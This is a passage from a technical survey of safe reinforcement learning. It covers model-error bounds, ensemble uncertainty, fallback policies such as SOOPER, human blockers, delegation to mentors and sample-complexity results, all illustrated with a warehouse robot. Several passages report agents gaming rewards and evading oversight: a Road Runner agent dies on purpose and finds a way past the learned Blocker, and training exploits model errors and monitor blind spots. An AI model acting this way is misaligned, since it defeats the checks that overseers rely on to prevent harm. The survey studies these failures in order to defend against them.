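*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this kind of argument to find the largest error in value that an imperfect model can cause.

If a delivery has 100 steps and $\alpha=0.001$, the expected cost can shift by almost 0.10, the robot's whole budget. At $\alpha=0.0002$, the shift is at most 0.02, so the planner should aim for an expected cost of 0.08 in the model. But if an action has two equally likely results, estimating their probabilities to within 0.0002 with 95% confidence takes about 24 million trials of that action in that state.

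The error grows faster if costs can occur at every step. With a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden zone, an $\alpha$ of 0.001 can shift the expected cost by 4.8. Early errors matter more because they affect every later step, so the bound grows roughly with the square of the episode length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

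A version of the bound in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) depends only on the model's average error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the model, so the model doesn't have to be equally accurate everywhere. For example, an error of 0.01 at two of the 100 steps and none at the others changes the collision cost by at most 0.02.

Total variation is a poor measure of error for continuous positions, because a deterministic prediction that is one millimetre off has the maximum error of 1. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures distance instead, and assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that small differences between states do not grow too fast. Errors in the dynamics and the reward then add up, each weighted by its own coefficient. With a discount factor of 0.95 and plausible smoothness constants (0.9 for the dynamics, 0.1 for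 the policy and 1 for the reward), one unit of dynamics error counts about 18 times as much as one unit of reward error.

A learned cost function adds its own error. If it is off by at most $\epsilon_c$ per step, the total becomes

$$\left|\hat V_c^{\pi}-V_c^{\pi}\right|\le H\epsilon_c+H\alpha .$$

With $\epsilon_c=0.0003$ and $\alpha=0.0002$, the shift is at most $0.03+0.02=0.05$, and the planner has to use a cost limit of 0.05. The model might estimate the baseline policy's cost at 0.09, so even a policy the builders know to be safe could fail the check.

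Reward errors add to the error in the predicted return in the same way. If the predicted return of every policy is accurate to within $x$, the allowed policy with the highest predicted return has a true return at most $2x$ below that of the best allowed policy, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's return by up to $x$ and underestimate the best policy's by up to $x$.

### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

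A model that is accurate on average can still mislead an optimiser, because the optimiser selects the policies with the most favourable errors. Suppose the builders compare 1,000 policies that all collide in 15% of deliveries, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. About six of the policies will appear to be within the budget of 0.10, and whichever of these the builders choose will still collide in 15% of deliveries.

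Training searches far more policies than this and can favour policies that exploit errors in the learned models, as it did with the humanoid robot and the teleporting box. *RENEW* (2026) proposes asking people which of two trajectories is more realistic and using their answers to correct the dynamics model, but finds this harder than learning a reward from preferences.

The usual defence is pessimism. As in the visual version of ActSafe, the disagreement among several neural networks, called an *ensemble*, serves as the measure of model uncertainty. Let $u(s,a)$ be an estimate of the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error in total variation, then

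$$V_c^{\pi}\le\mathbb E_{\hat P,\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(c(s_h,a_h)+u(s_h,a_h)\right)\right].$$

The robot can therefore treat uncertainty as an additional cost. A policy with a predicted cost of 0.06 passes if its average uncertainty is 0.0003 per step, which brings the sum to 0.09, but fails at 0.0005, which brings it to 0.11. Pace and colleagues protect the return in a similar way by subtracting uncertainty penalties from the reward. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps imagined episodes within the region where the ensemble is certain enough.

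Pessimism can also rule out good policies because the model's predictions for them are uncertain. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that current methods are often too pessimistic and proposes sampling plausible dynamics instead of penalising uncertainty. Sampling may improve the return, but the algorithm would still have to check the budget under each sample, as Vignola and colleagues do.

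### Can neural networks estimate their own errors?

The inequality for pessimism holds only if $u$ is large enough. An ensemble can rank its predictions correctly by reliability and still greatly underestimate their errors.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, studied a published dynamics model for a four-legged robot, in which disagreement among five predictors is used as a penalty. The disagreement ranked errors well but understated their size. At a horizon of 100 steps, its rank correlation with actual error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. Even for a single step, the share was only 16%.

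The five predictors share most of their network, so they tend to make the same mistakes. During a long prediction, each one also receives the group's average as its next input, so their separate errors never build up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the share at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

A larger penalty can compensate for part of this. Covering 68% of the errors would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 for one step, but by 31 for 100 steps. Separate factors for each horizon brought the share close to 68%, but only 84% of errors at 100 steps were within two standard deviations, instead of the predicted 95%. Large errors, which are the most likely to cause a collision, were therefore still more common than predicted. On recordings that the models were not trained on, such factors worked in only 72 of 180 tests. Singh used data from one robot with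 one gait and trained no policy, so it isn't known how much harm the underestimates would do.

The ranking itself can fail when a model works from camera images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the type of model used in Dreamer, a popular algorithm that compresses images and predicts the future in compressed form. On four simulated control tasks, they used the model to predict 50 steps and then carried out the same actions in the simulator. The predicted and actual body positions drifted apart, but the ensemble's uncertainty did not grow. When the model started from an unfamiliar state, its uncertainty was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states.

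Berger and colleagues explain that the imagined trajectory drifts back towards situations common in the training data, where the networks' predictions agree. The model also systematically predicted too much reward. In the warehouse, a model trained mostly on empty aisles might leave a person out of its predictions, and the networks in the ensemble would then all predict a clear aisle. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't solve this, because the problem comes from how the model represents the world.

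*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that good calibration on average is not enough either. A model's 95% intervals can miss every outcome on wet floors and still contain 95% of outcomes overall, if only 1% of predictions concern wet floors and the intervals contain 96% of outcomes on dry floors.

Neural ensembles can still be useful, as in the experiments where the race car stayed within its budget. But the evidence from 2026 does not support using disagreement between an ensemble's models as a numerical bound on collisions. Their disagreement is better suited to deciding where to collect more data and when to stop trusting a plan.

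### Why separate guarantees do not combine

Suppose the dynamics model, the cost model and the training algorithm are each guaranteed to meet their specification with probability 0.95. The probability that all three do could be as low as 0.85, because the failure probabilities may add up. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) adds the failure probabilities of many separate estimates. Builders can't multiply the three probabilities, because the failures may not be independent. To guarantee 0.95 overall, they need about 0.983 for each component.

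A greater difficulty is that the guarantees may apply to policies other than the one training produces. Suppose the dynamics model's average error on the exploration data is 0.0001, and all of it comes from a wet aisle where the robot spent 1% of its steps, so the average error in that aisle is 0.01. If the trained policy spends 10% of its steps there, the overall average rises to 0.001, which can shift the cost of a 100-step delivery by the whole budget. The model's guarantee for the exploration data is still true. The same problem can occur with a cost model that people checked only on certain clips.

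A proof for one component can also depend on an assumption that another component violates. Ni and Kamgarpour's log barrier is safe because the algorithm measures costs in the real environment. If the algorithm instead uses deliveries simulated by the learned model, more samples bring its cost estimate closer to the model's cost, which includes the model's error.

A combined proof would need error bounds that hold simultaneously for every policy the algorithm might choose. SWEET provides such a bound for the dynamics, but it assumes a known cost function and either a finite number of states or a limited set of features. The builders would then have to subtract an allowance for each error from the cost limit. If the limit is 0.10 and they allow 0.02 for the dynamics, 0.03 for the learned cost and 0.01 for a training algorithm that stops slightly over its target, the target in the model is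 0.04, which is the true cost of the baseline policy they started with.

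## Learning in the real environment with a fallback policy or human help

After the builders of the warehouse robot subtract allowances for every model error, their models may not justify replacing the baseline policy. The robot can improve the models only by working in the real warehouse. A new policy can act there while still learning, as long as the baseline policy or a person can take over before it does harm.

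### Handing over to the baseline policy

Wendl and colleagues call their algorithm SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). Before each action $a_h$ that the new policy proposes, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come:

$$\Phi_h = \sum_{i<h} c(s_i,a_i) + \bar Q(s_h,a_h).$$

The forecast $\bar Q$ is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the baseline policy, plus an allowance for the model's uncertainty at every step. The full method also discounts later costs. If $\Phi_h$ is below the budget $d$, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the baseline policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

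The theory requires a cost that changes smoothly, so suppose the builders assign a small cost each time the robot comes close to someone and keep the budget at 0.10.

| Step | Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted cost to come | Uncertainty allowance | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave the loading bay | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | New policy |
| 2 | Pass close to a person | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | New policy |
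| 3 | Continue down the aisle | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | New policy |
| 4 | Turn into a busy aisle | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 | Baseline policy |

The turn would bring the sum to 0.12, so the baseline policy takes over. It should still be able to finish within the budget, because at step 3 SOOPER calculated that a handover right afterwards would bring the total to 0.07. The robot has used 0.03 of that since the start of the delivery, which leaves 0.04 for the baseline.

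SOOPER trains the new policy in the dynamics model, where an imagined episode ends as soon as the sum reaches the budget. The policy then receives a final reward, which is a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would still earn. Suppose the robot has earned 1 when it proposes the turn, and the baseline would earn at least 2 more. The imagined episode is then worth 3, so training favours a detour that earns 5 without a handover. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy, because the training problem no longer contains a constraint. In earlier methods, designers had to tune the final reward themselves.

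When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the policy could not learn that it was triggering the baseline, and it kept incurring high costs in two tasks. With the early endings, the policy triggered the baseline less often as training went on. The policy also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it gathers useful data while pursuing the task, whereas ActSafe explores in a separate phase.

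### What the theorems cover

The safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics and costs, and error estimates that hold everywhere at once. The baseline must be safe under all dynamics that fit the prior knowledge, and its expected cost in every state must be no higher than the best policy's. The second condition rules out a baseline that is generally cautious but handles one narrow aisle badly.

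The proof has a gap. It treats episodes with and without a handover separately, although chance can decide which kind occurs. Suppose the model is perfect, and the robot's first action leads with equal probability to a crowded aisle, where the baseline's expected cost is 0.18, or to an empty one, where it is 0. The forecast is 0.09, so SOOPER allows the action. In the crowded aisle, the baseline takes over at an expected cost of 0.18. In the empty aisle, the forecast has fallen to 0, so SOOPER allows a short cut with an expected cost of 0.09. The expected cost of the whole delivery is

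$$0.5\times0.18+0.5\times0.09=0.135,$$

which exceeds the budget. After good luck the robot spends what it has saved, but after bad luck it cannot get back what it has lost.

The builders could close the gap by keeping a running total of how much each action raises the forecast above the baseline's expected cost from the same state. The baseline would take over before the total exceeded its safety margin of 0.06. In the example, the first action raises the forecast from 0.04 to 0.09 and uses 0.05 of the margin. The short cut would add 0.09 and push the total past the margin, so the baseline would take over in the empty aisle too, and the expected cost would be 0.09.

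The proof also requires a very large allowance for uncertainty. For a robot with four state variables, costs of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies the model's uncertainty at each step, measured in standard deviations of the noise, by about 300, even with a favourable choice of the other constants. The new policy could not act at all until the uncertainties along a whole delivery added up to less than 0.0002 standard deviations. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues chose a multiplier themselves and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, which can greatly understate the real error.

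A further theorem bounds the total return lost over $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy, by the order of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the robot could learn about the dynamics from the data. This bound guarantees that the average loss tends to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$, as it does for very smooth dynamics. The main theorems treat the cost and reward functions as known. Wendl and colleagues outline an extension in which the robot learns both functions, with an added allowance for errors in the cost, but it must receive a measurement of each at every step.

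### How well SOOPER worked

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained baseline policies under slightly wrong dynamics, then let SOOPER continue learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks, with five training runs each, and did at least as well as any other method that did so. It also remained safe when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that range from $-1$ to 1. These tests measured cost as an average over 128 episodes, so they provide little information about the worst episodes.

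The hardware test of SOOPER used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three obstacles made of tyres. The baseline came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car stayed within its budget and ended with about twice the baseline's reward. In another test, the baseline came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely. As in the race-car test by Vignola and colleagues, the obstacles did not move.

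A good baseline also speeds up learning. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues made the goal harder to find by halving its size. Policies that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. A version that started from the old policy and braked in an emergency was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback policy still headed for the goal.

### Shields, safety filters and recovery policies

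SOOPER is one of several methods in which a safeguard overrides the learning policy. These methods differ mainly in what the builders have to know beforehand.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Blocks unsafe actions and substitutes safe ones | A correct safety check for every state the robot may reach |
| Safety filter | Changes an action if no safe manoeuvre would remain after it | A dynamics model with reliable error bounds, a safe manoeuvre, known unsafe states |
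| Recovery policy | Steers away when a learned estimate of danger gets too high | Examples of danger, and enough time to recover |
| Emergency stop | Halts the robot when no action is known to be safe | A stop that is harmless in every state |
| SOOPER | Hands over for the rest of the episode when the forecast reaches the budget | A safe baseline policy, a cost function, a dynamics model with reliable error estimates |

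Even the simplest-looking fallback, an emergency stop, can be unsafe, because a loaded robot at full speed needs some distance to stop and may end up in front of a fire exit. Recovery policies can also fail, because a robot already sliding towards someone may have no action left that helps.

A shield can work with approximate knowledge. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) considers a helper who can estimate the long-run value of every action to within $\beta$. The shield blocks any action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest one. This never blocks the best action and never allows an action more than $4\beta$ worse than the best.

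Abel and colleagues conclude that the agent's whole policy also stays within $4\beta$ of the optimum, but small losses can add up. If the helper's estimates of collision probability are accurate to within 0.01, each allowed action may raise that probability by 0.04. Over a 20-step delivery, the bound on the total increase is 0.80. A shield that checks single actions therefore needs far more accurate estimates than its per-step guarantee implies, or it must track the risk it has already allowed.

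### A person who blocks dangerous actions

If nobody can write a safety check, a person can block unsafe actions while a classifier learns to imitate the person's decisions. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a person watched each agent for the first 4.5 hours of training. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learned from these decisions, then took over from the person for the rest of training.

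In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. The Blocker was still needed after training, because even after mastering the game, the original agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes.

In Road Runner, the method reduced deaths on the first level from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. An earlier version did worse. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained few examples of this behavior.

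Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker allowed only a twentieth as many deaths, so a few labelling mistakes had caused most of the earlier ones. An agent that earns more reward by getting past the Blocker will in effect search for its errors, so the Blocker may be less accurate later in training than it was on recorded actions.

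They estimate the human time needed as

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120 give about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If it had started at that level, the same training set would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues put the time at a year or more.

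The warehouse builders would face the same problem. If a dangerous situation comes up in 4% of deliveries and the classifier needs 120 examples, a person has to watch 3,000 deliveries. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, and it would take longer with a safer starting policy. Staging dangerous situations with padded dummies could provide examples sooner, but only of dangers the builders think of.

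Newer work automates more of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy that decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last safeguard. That person no longer has to correct every failure, but must notice when the intervention agent is wrong.

### Delegating a decision

People don't have to watch an agent constantly if it can recognise in time when it needs to ask for help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a rule for when to ask in environments with traps. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates the action to an advisor and observes what the advisor does.

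In every state, the advisor must avoid any action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, and it must take an optimal action with probability above some $\epsilon$. It doesn't have to perform well otherwise. If no action leads to a trap, even an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the dynamics and the advisor's behaviour. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action cannot lead to a trap as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, because the advisor never enters one. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

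In the earlier example, a robot faces two doors, one of which hides an open lift shaft. The advisor always takes the other door. Neither door passes the robot's check, so it delegates to the advisor. When the advisor goes right, the robot rules out the hypothesis that the shaft is on the right, and from then on it can use the right-hand door by itself.

Kosoy proves that the agent's loss, as a share of the best possible reward, tends to zero as its planning horizon grows. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on this loss falls by a factor of 10, while the typical number of delegations grows by about the same factor. Since entering a trap loses a fixed share of the long-run reward, the probability of entering one must also tend to zero. Some risk remains because the agent drops very unlikely hypotheses and may drop the true one.

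The bound is weak for realistic horizons. With 10 hypotheses, five actions and an advisor who acts optimally at least a tenth of the time, the horizon must exceed 30 million steps before the bound rules out losing everything, even ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant. The theorem also requires a known reward function and finite numbers of states and hypotheses.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

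A robot never sees exactly the same state twice, so in their 2025 paper Plaut and colleagues replaced the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity between states. Their agent predicts what a mentor would do in the current state. It then finds the most similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the distance to that state is greater than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise, it acts on its prediction. It also sometimes asks at random to improve its predictions.

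The guarantee depends on an assumption called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from state $s'$ in a nearby state $s$ raises the probability of an irreparable error by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. With $L = 0.1$ and a distance threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a wrong prediction adds at most 0.005 to that probability. The learning algorithm also limits the number of wrong predictions.

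Plaut and colleagues (2024) show why the mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. If the space of situations is divided into very many small regions, and the safe action in one region gives no information about the safe action in any other, an agent that rarely asks the mentor must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but over a long enough time these risks add up to near-certain catastrophe.

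Under these assumptions, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe over $T$ steps tends to zero as $T$ grows, and so does the share of steps at which it asks for help. The 2025 paper extends this result to reward, showing that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even though the agent is never reset and some of its errors may be irreversible. The theorem compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that falls into a trap does not count as successful just because it then acts as well as the trap allows.

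This result fits the warehouse builders' problem unusually well, because the agent never observes rewards and starts with no knowledge of the dynamics. But the agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform a poor but safe advisor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

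The number of questions is the main obstacle. With $n$ state variables, it grows over $T$ steps at most in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring other factors. For a robot described by four variables, this bound is $T^{0.9}$, or about 250,000 questions in a million steps. The bound would fall below 1% of steps only after about $10^{20}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably. They also acknowledge that the algorithm requires perfect measurements of similarity, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

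*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent that could not consult an expert during training can decide when to hand over control to one in environments that have changed. The paper provides a set of test environments with simulated experts for comparing rules for making this decision.

### Slow or mistaken helpers, and late harm

The theorems about delegation assume that the environment does not change while the agent waits for an answer. A person needed 0.8 seconds to judge one observation in Pong, and in that time the warehouse robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second, travels 1.2 metres. It therefore has to ask well in advance and do something safe while it waits, such as slowing down or following its baseline policy. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some environments an algorithm could block any unfamiliar action and send it to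 a person to review later. The algorithm would have to recognise every new kind of danger, since a single miss could cause a catastrophe.

Training on a computer can pause while a person reviews an action, so people can monitor language-model agents as they learn. But at 0.8 seconds per action, reviewing 100 million actions one at a time would take about two and a half years. Developers could use an automated monitor instead, but the agent may learn behaviour that the monitor does not recognise, as happened with the Blocker in Road Runner. Monitoring also matters when an agent can do no physical harm. Saunders and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it offline, and argue that operators watching in real time could have prevented this.

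Mistakes by the helper affect each method differently. If a robot proposes a dangerous action in 20% of deliveries and an overseer misses 5% of these, a dangerous action gets through in 1% of deliveries. This calculation fails if the robot learns which dangers the overseer tends to miss. In Kosoy's method, a single mistake can have lasting effects. Suppose the advisor once speeds round a blind corner and meets nobody. The robot then rules out every hypothesis under which a safe advisor would never do this, including the one with the correct dynamics. It may conclude that speeding round the corner is safe and keep doing it.

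Some harms appear only after the delivery has ended. If the robot stacks crates badly and the shelf collapses overnight, SOOPER records no cost for the delivery and continues to underestimate the cost of similar ones. A person who blocks only immediate dangers would not stop the robot either. A mentor who knows how to stack crates can prevent the collapse, because the robot copies the mentor's action without having to see the result. For harms that nobody foresees, the builders need records that connect the accident to the actions that caused it, and they have to add the missing cost before the robot learns from those deliveries again.

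## What safety during training costs the final policy

Every safeguard limits what the warehouse robot may try, which can have three drawbacks. The robot may need more deliveries to learn the same things. It may earn less while it learns, because it makes many of those deliveries with its baseline policy. And its final policy may be worse than the best one within the budget. Over a long working life, the first two drawbacks matter less and less, but a worse final policy keeps reducing what the robot earns per delivery.

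### When the best route is out of reach

Suppose a corridor leads to a second packing station. A delivery there earns a reward of 7, while the best delivery on the robot's own side earns 4. The robot starts at position 0 and moves in steps of one metre. Each position has a safety value that must stay above 0, and the builders know only that this value changes by at most 1 per metre.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
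|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True safety value | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Can the robot show that it is safe? | Start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Every position is in fact safe. The robot may enter a new position if the value at some position it has measured, minus the distance between them, is above 0. This rule takes it as far as position 3. Even if the robot measures the value there enough times to know that it is exactly 0.8, it can't rule out a value of −0.2 at position 4, so it may not go there.

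Turchetta and colleagues prove this limit in general. With high probability, their algorithm treats a state as safe only if perfect measurements, beginning from the starting set, could also establish that it is safe. In theorems about this kind of exploration, "optimal" therefore means the best the robot can do within the reachable region, which here is 4 rather than 7.

The robot could use the corridor if the builders established that the safety value changes by at most 0.7 per metre, because position 4 and all the remaining positions would then pass. A person could also drive the robot across once, which would give it safe positions on the far side to start from.

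Theorems for methods that mix policies, such as SWEET, compare the robot's policy with the best of all policies within the budget, because the robot can occasionally cross the corridor before anyone knows the corridor is safe.

### How much more data an exact budget takes

Some of the extra data is necessary even if learning harms nobody. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, consider an agent that can ask a simulator for the result of any action in any state. They compare two demands on the final policy. Under *relaxed feasibility*, its return must be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible and its expected cost may exceed the budget by up to $\epsilon$. Under *strict feasibility*, the return must be just as good and the cost may not exceed the budget at all. Leaving out logarithms, the agent needs about

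$$N_{\text{relaxed}} = \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{strict}} = \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\Delta^2}$$

samples, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Delta$ is the safety margin of the safest possible policy.

Under relaxed feasibility, the number of samples needed is the same as for a problem without constraints. Strict feasibility multiplies that number by $1/\left((1-\gamma)\Delta\right)^2$, where $(1-\gamma)\Delta$ is the margin as a share of the largest possible total cost. If the margin is a tenth of that total, the agent needs about 100 times as much data. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for strict feasibility, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\Delta$.

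The factor arises because the agent has to aim below the budget to allow for errors. Suppose standing still has zero cost and zero reward, so $\Delta = 0.10$. The robot can lower its expected cost from 0.10 to 0.09 by standing still in a tenth of its deliveries, but this also reduces its return by a tenth. To lose no more than 1%, it has to aim for 0.099, and its cost estimate has to be accurate to 0.001. Under relaxed feasibility, an error of 0.01 would be acceptable. Ten times the accuracy takes about 100 times the data, which matches the factor in the theorem.

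The same inverse square appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which treats tasks that never end. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes the simulator, so the agent has to reach states to learn about them. For episodes of $H$ steps, strict feasibility then multiplies the number of samples required by $H^2/\Delta^2$, while relaxed feasibility still requires no extra samples. These theorems concern the policy the agent returns at the end. Safe exploration can require many more samples. In the warehouse example, tight margins raised SWEET's bound 10,000-fold.

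### What it costs to stay within the budget in every episode

The reward lost during learning is the *regret*, the total difference in return between the best policy within the budget and the policies the robot actually runs. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study how small it can be if, with high probability, no episode's policy may exceed the budget. Their agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most $\beta$. Before each episode, it works out a pessimistic estimate $w$ of the cost of the policy it wants to try. If $w$ is above the budget $d$, it tries that policy only with probability

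$$\frac{d-\beta}{w-\beta}$$

and runs the baseline otherwise. At the start, the warehouse robot has to assume that an untried policy always collides, so $w = 1$. With $\beta = 0.04$ and $d = 0.10$, it can try the new policy in 6.25% of deliveries. If the baseline's expected cost were 0.09, the share would be only 1.1%. A baseline's safety margin therefore determines how fast the robot can learn, even if its return is poor.

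The margin also appears in the regret. Let $\kappa$ be the safety margin of the baseline and $K$ the number of episodes. Leaving out the size of the problem, earlier algorithms without violations had a regret of at least about $\sqrt K/\kappa$. Zuo and Stradi first have the agent search for a safer baseline, using the same mixing rule, and stop when it has one whose margin is at least half the largest possible. This reduces the regret to about

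$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\kappa\Delta}.$$

For 10,000 deliveries with $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.10$, the first formula gives 10,000 and the second gives 2,000. The warehouse robot would gain little from the search, because its baseline's margin of 0.06 is more than half of $\Delta$.

No algorithm that stays within the budget can do fundamentally better. Zuo and Stradi show where the term $1/(\kappa\Delta)$ comes from with two environments that differ only in which of two rewarding actions is safe. A policy that stays within the budget in both environments can take these actions with a probability of at most about $\kappa/\Delta$. Each attempt yields information proportional to $\Delta^2$, so an episode yields about $\kappa\Delta$ on average. The agent therefore has to run mostly its baseline for about $1/(\kappa\Delta)$ episodes before it can tell the environments apart.

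Without a known safe policy, some violations are unavoidable. Müller and colleagues limit how fast these add up when safe episodes cannot cancel dangerous ones. The earlier *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) achieved a good rate, but its method takes a lot of computing and, according to Zuo and colleagues, needs a known safe policy.

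| Result | Growth of lost return | Growth of violations | What the agent starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | A known safe policy |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | No known safe policy |
| Zuo and colleagues | $K^{5/6}$ | Almost none | No known safe policy |
| Zuo and Stradi | $\sqrt K$ | No violations | A baseline with a known margin |

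After a million episodes, $\sqrt K$ is 1,000, $K^{5/6}$ is 100,000 and $K^{0.93}$ is about 380,000. At the rate of $K^{0.93}$, halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. In a small simulation with five states, the 2024 algorithm did better than this rate with settings tuned by experiment, while the ordinary Lagrangian method kept violating the constraint throughout the run.

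### Why a guarantee of optimality can be fatal

These bounds assume a finite number of states and fixed dynamics. Cohen and colleagues drop both assumptions and show that an agent guaranteed to become optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

Suppose a robot has driven down a steep ramp 50 times, gained nothing, and never does it again. Its experience also fits an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st descent and then gives the maximum reward forever. In that environment, the robot misses this reward whenever it drives away from the top of the ramp, so it never becomes optimal there. An agent that is certain to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate must therefore go down a 51st time, then a 52nd, and so on forever. If each descent has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 10,000 descents is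 at most about 1 in 22,000.

The conclusion assumes that nobody resets or repairs the agent, and that the guarantee covers even environments whose rules change after 50 tries. An agent that may assume fixed dynamics has less reason to try again. The fatal opportunity must also keep coming back, with at least some fixed chance of destruction each time. If it stops coming back, the agent counts as incapacitated under the theorem.

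An agent could stop exploring if it found a way to earn near-maximal reward forever, but the known algorithms with this guarantee try everything anyway. An agent that has to be optimal only on average over time is either destroyed or eventually stops getting regular opportunities to destroy itself, which is a slightly weaker conclusion.

An agent can avoid this outcome by accepting that it may never find the best policy. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action that yields 0.5 per step or a risky one that yields nothing until some unknown time, if ever, and 1 per step after that. At first, the agent considers it equally likely that the risky action will eventually yield a reward and that it never will. Trying it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the risky action fails at step 100, a later attempt is worth less than 0.46,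 so an agent that weighs the odds stops trying it, even though it may miss a permanent reward of 1.

Mentee, a proposed agent, explores only by handing control to a mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely hands over control. While exploring, it is only as safe as the mentor.

### What the benchmarks show

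OpenAI released Safety Gym partly to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while they learn. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added new robots, camera-only tasks and teams of agents, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. Such comparisons need many training runs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a much faster set of simulated tasks, measured how much final scores vary between runs. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average, and with five, about 22%.

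They therefore ran each method ten times and trained every policy for 500 million steps with a cost budget of 25. The table compares PPO, an ordinary algorithm that ignores costs, with whichever method achieved the highest return within the budget. It shows six of the eight tasks, at the easiest of three levels.

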